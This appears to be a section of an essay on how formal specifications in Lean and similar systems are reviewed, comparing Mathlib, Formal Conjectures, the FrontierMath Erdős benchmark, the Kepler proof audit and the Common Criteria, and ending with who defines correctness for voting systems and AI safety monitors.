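Mathlib, Lean's shared library, has its own review process for definitions. Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind repository, collects Lean statements of open problems. The research group Epoch AI used many of these statements in the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. The proof assistant researcher Mark Adams proposed an audit of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products.

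| Arrangement | Who writes the specification | Who reviews it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | any contributor | other contributors, then a maintainer | volunteers' time, and often a long wait |
| Formal Conjectures | any contributor | other contributors and the repository's maintainers | little at first, more when somebody has to interpret a solution |
| FrontierMath Erdős | contributors (50 statements) and an AI pipeline (18) | Thomas Bloom | one expert's time |
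| Kepler audit | the mathematicians who ran the project | an auditor | reading the theorem and its definitions, and rerunning the proof |
| Common Criteria | usually the vendor | a licensed laboratory | often hundreds of thousands of dollars, which the vendor pays |

Besides reading a new definition, Mathlib's reviewers expect its author to prove basic facts about it, which exposes many mistakes. For a definition of perfect numbers, one such fact is that 6 is perfect. Other contributors then use the definition in their own theorems and may discover that something they expected to prove isn't true. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they could use a Mathlib definition that experts had already vetted.

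The statement of an open problem gets much less testing, because it has no proof and few theorems build on it. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that another team ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. The answer to another depended on the definition of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for a second, and it is still open for a third.

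For Epoch's benchmark, Bloom made such choices in advance. When a problem had several versions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. He also checked all 18 AI-written statements against the original problems. He knows Erdős's problems unusually well, but he co-authored the benchmark, so this wasn't an outside review.

Running the benchmark also tested the statements. Five AI models attempted all 68, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and only one model solved any, with two solutions. A statement with a forgotten boundary case would probably have been solved quickly, so the 338 failures are decent evidence that few of the statements were trivially wrong. They give no evidence about whether some statements differ slightly from the intended problem but are just as hard. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17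 of the 68 as solved.

Adams's 2016 paper, *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, argues that somebody should independently audit any large formal proof. In the Kepler case, the theorem to read is short. It considers balls of radius 1 that don't overlap, and says that for every such arrangement there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within distance r of the origin is at most

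πr³/√18 + cr²

The auditor has to recognize this as Kepler's conjecture. The number π/√18, about 0.74, is the largest share of space that the balls can fill, and the cr² term allows for balls near the edge. The auditor also has to read the definitions behind the statement and check how the parts of the proof fit together, because the team proved one part in a different proof assistant. That is still far less reading than 500,000 lines. But Adams is also a co-author of the proof, which suggests that few people could have done the audit.

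Under the Common Criteria, a vendor first writes a "security target", which lists the threats to the product, the assumptions about its surroundings and what the product must do. A laboratory evaluates this document before it evaluates the product. This order is sensible because there is little point in testing a product against requirements that don't make sense.

A laboratory can approve a specification that doesn't suit the buyer. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate based partly on requirements from the US National Security Agency. Those requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, which wasn't a safe assumption for a computer connected to the internet. The evaluators had done what they promised, and anyone could find this limit in the published requirements.

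### Separate authors and too few readers

*FrontierMath Erdős* separates writing the statement from writing the proof. The AI model receives a fixed statement, and Comparator rejects a proof of anything else. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a company that supplies both the AI system and its verification has a conflict of interest. De Moura, who wrote the essay, created Lean and so stands to benefit from this argument. The conflict matters more for specifications than for proofs. Anyone can check a proof with an independent kernel, but a company that chooses its own specification can choose one that its product already meets.

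Adding reviewers helps less when an error is hard to see. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of catching an error, five reviewers will all miss it about 3% of the time. If the chance is 10%, as it was for the shared-elements postcondition, ten reviewers will all miss it about 35% of the time. A different kind of check, such as testing the postcondition on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], would find that error at once.

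Qualified reviewers are also scarce, because they need to know both the formal language and the subject. Few people know both Lean and the sporadic groups, for example. According to Proofs and Prompts, OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 results the company released in October. An expert could easily need longer than that to check the definitions behind one result.

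Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, report on two meetings of researchers and engineers, each with roughly 30 to 40 people. They conclude that judging whether a specification captures what people want will become a defining skill for software engineers, who needn't be experts in formal methods to learn it. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, since neither expertise nor programming experience helped much. But ordinary courses rarely teach people to look for loopholes. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes for a living.

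Another approach is to ask less of readers. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), users judge whether examples of a system's behaviour are acceptable, without seeing any formulas. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it, and the method works even with millions of candidates. In *LeanReviewBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judges Lean statements first. If a statement has a history of repairs, people review it when the model gives no clear verdict or when its verdict conflicts with that history, for example by approving a version that somebody later fixed. People therefore don't review cases where the model and the history are wrong in the same way.

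### Taking someone's word for it

In his essay on Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls accepting a Lean check an appeal to authority. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every claim until the argument compels agreement. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes this skepticism but is an unsatisfying substitute for a person's own.

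One part of Friedman's objection will remain however much Lean improves. A reader can rerun the check on a proof, but there is no similar check for the statement. Someone who can't read the definitions has to take another person's word that they are right, even if many kernels have accepted the proof.

Relying on authority is reasonable when readers can tell who checked what. Mathlib's reviews are public, so a reader can look up who approved a definition and what objections came up. But Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, so a reader who accepts Axiom's classification theorem as stated may not be relying on any expert's judgment of those definitions.

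### Who decides what "correct" means

So far, reviewers have usually had something to compare a specification with, such as an old theorem or a published standard. In his essay, de Moura asks who decides what "correct" means when a specification "encodes values, not just logic". His examples are a medical device, a voting system and an AI safety monitor.

For a voting system, a programmer might write:

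```lean
def MostVotes (ballots : List Nat) (winner : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ c : Nat, ballots.count c ≤ ballots.count winner
```

Under `MostVotes`, each ballot is the number of one candidate, and no candidate may have more ballots than the winner. Suppose four of nine voters rank the candidates Ana, Ben, Cal; three rank them Ben, Cal, Ana; and two rank them Cal, Ben, Ana. Ana wins under `MostVotes` with four first choices. Under a runoff rule, Cal drops out, both of Cal's voters switch to Ben, and Ben wins five to four. An AI system could write a program for either rule and prove it correct.

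De Moura argues that publishing a specification makes the choice explicit and open to audit, though it doesn't answer such questions. Anyone who can read `MostVotes` can see that it ignores second choices and allows either candidate to win a tie, and can ask before the election how officials will break one. Both facts would be much harder to discover by reading a large program.

Publishing a specification helps only if someone able to read it does so, and publication doesn't give people who object the power to change it. For elections, a legislature sets the voting rule, and voters can replace the legislature. For medical devices, regulators have the power to require changes. For an AI safety monitor, the company that builds the AI system may also write the definition of a violation. Even if the company published that definition with a valid proof that the monitor catches everything it covers,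 people who think the definition leaves out something dangerous would still have to persuade the company to change it.
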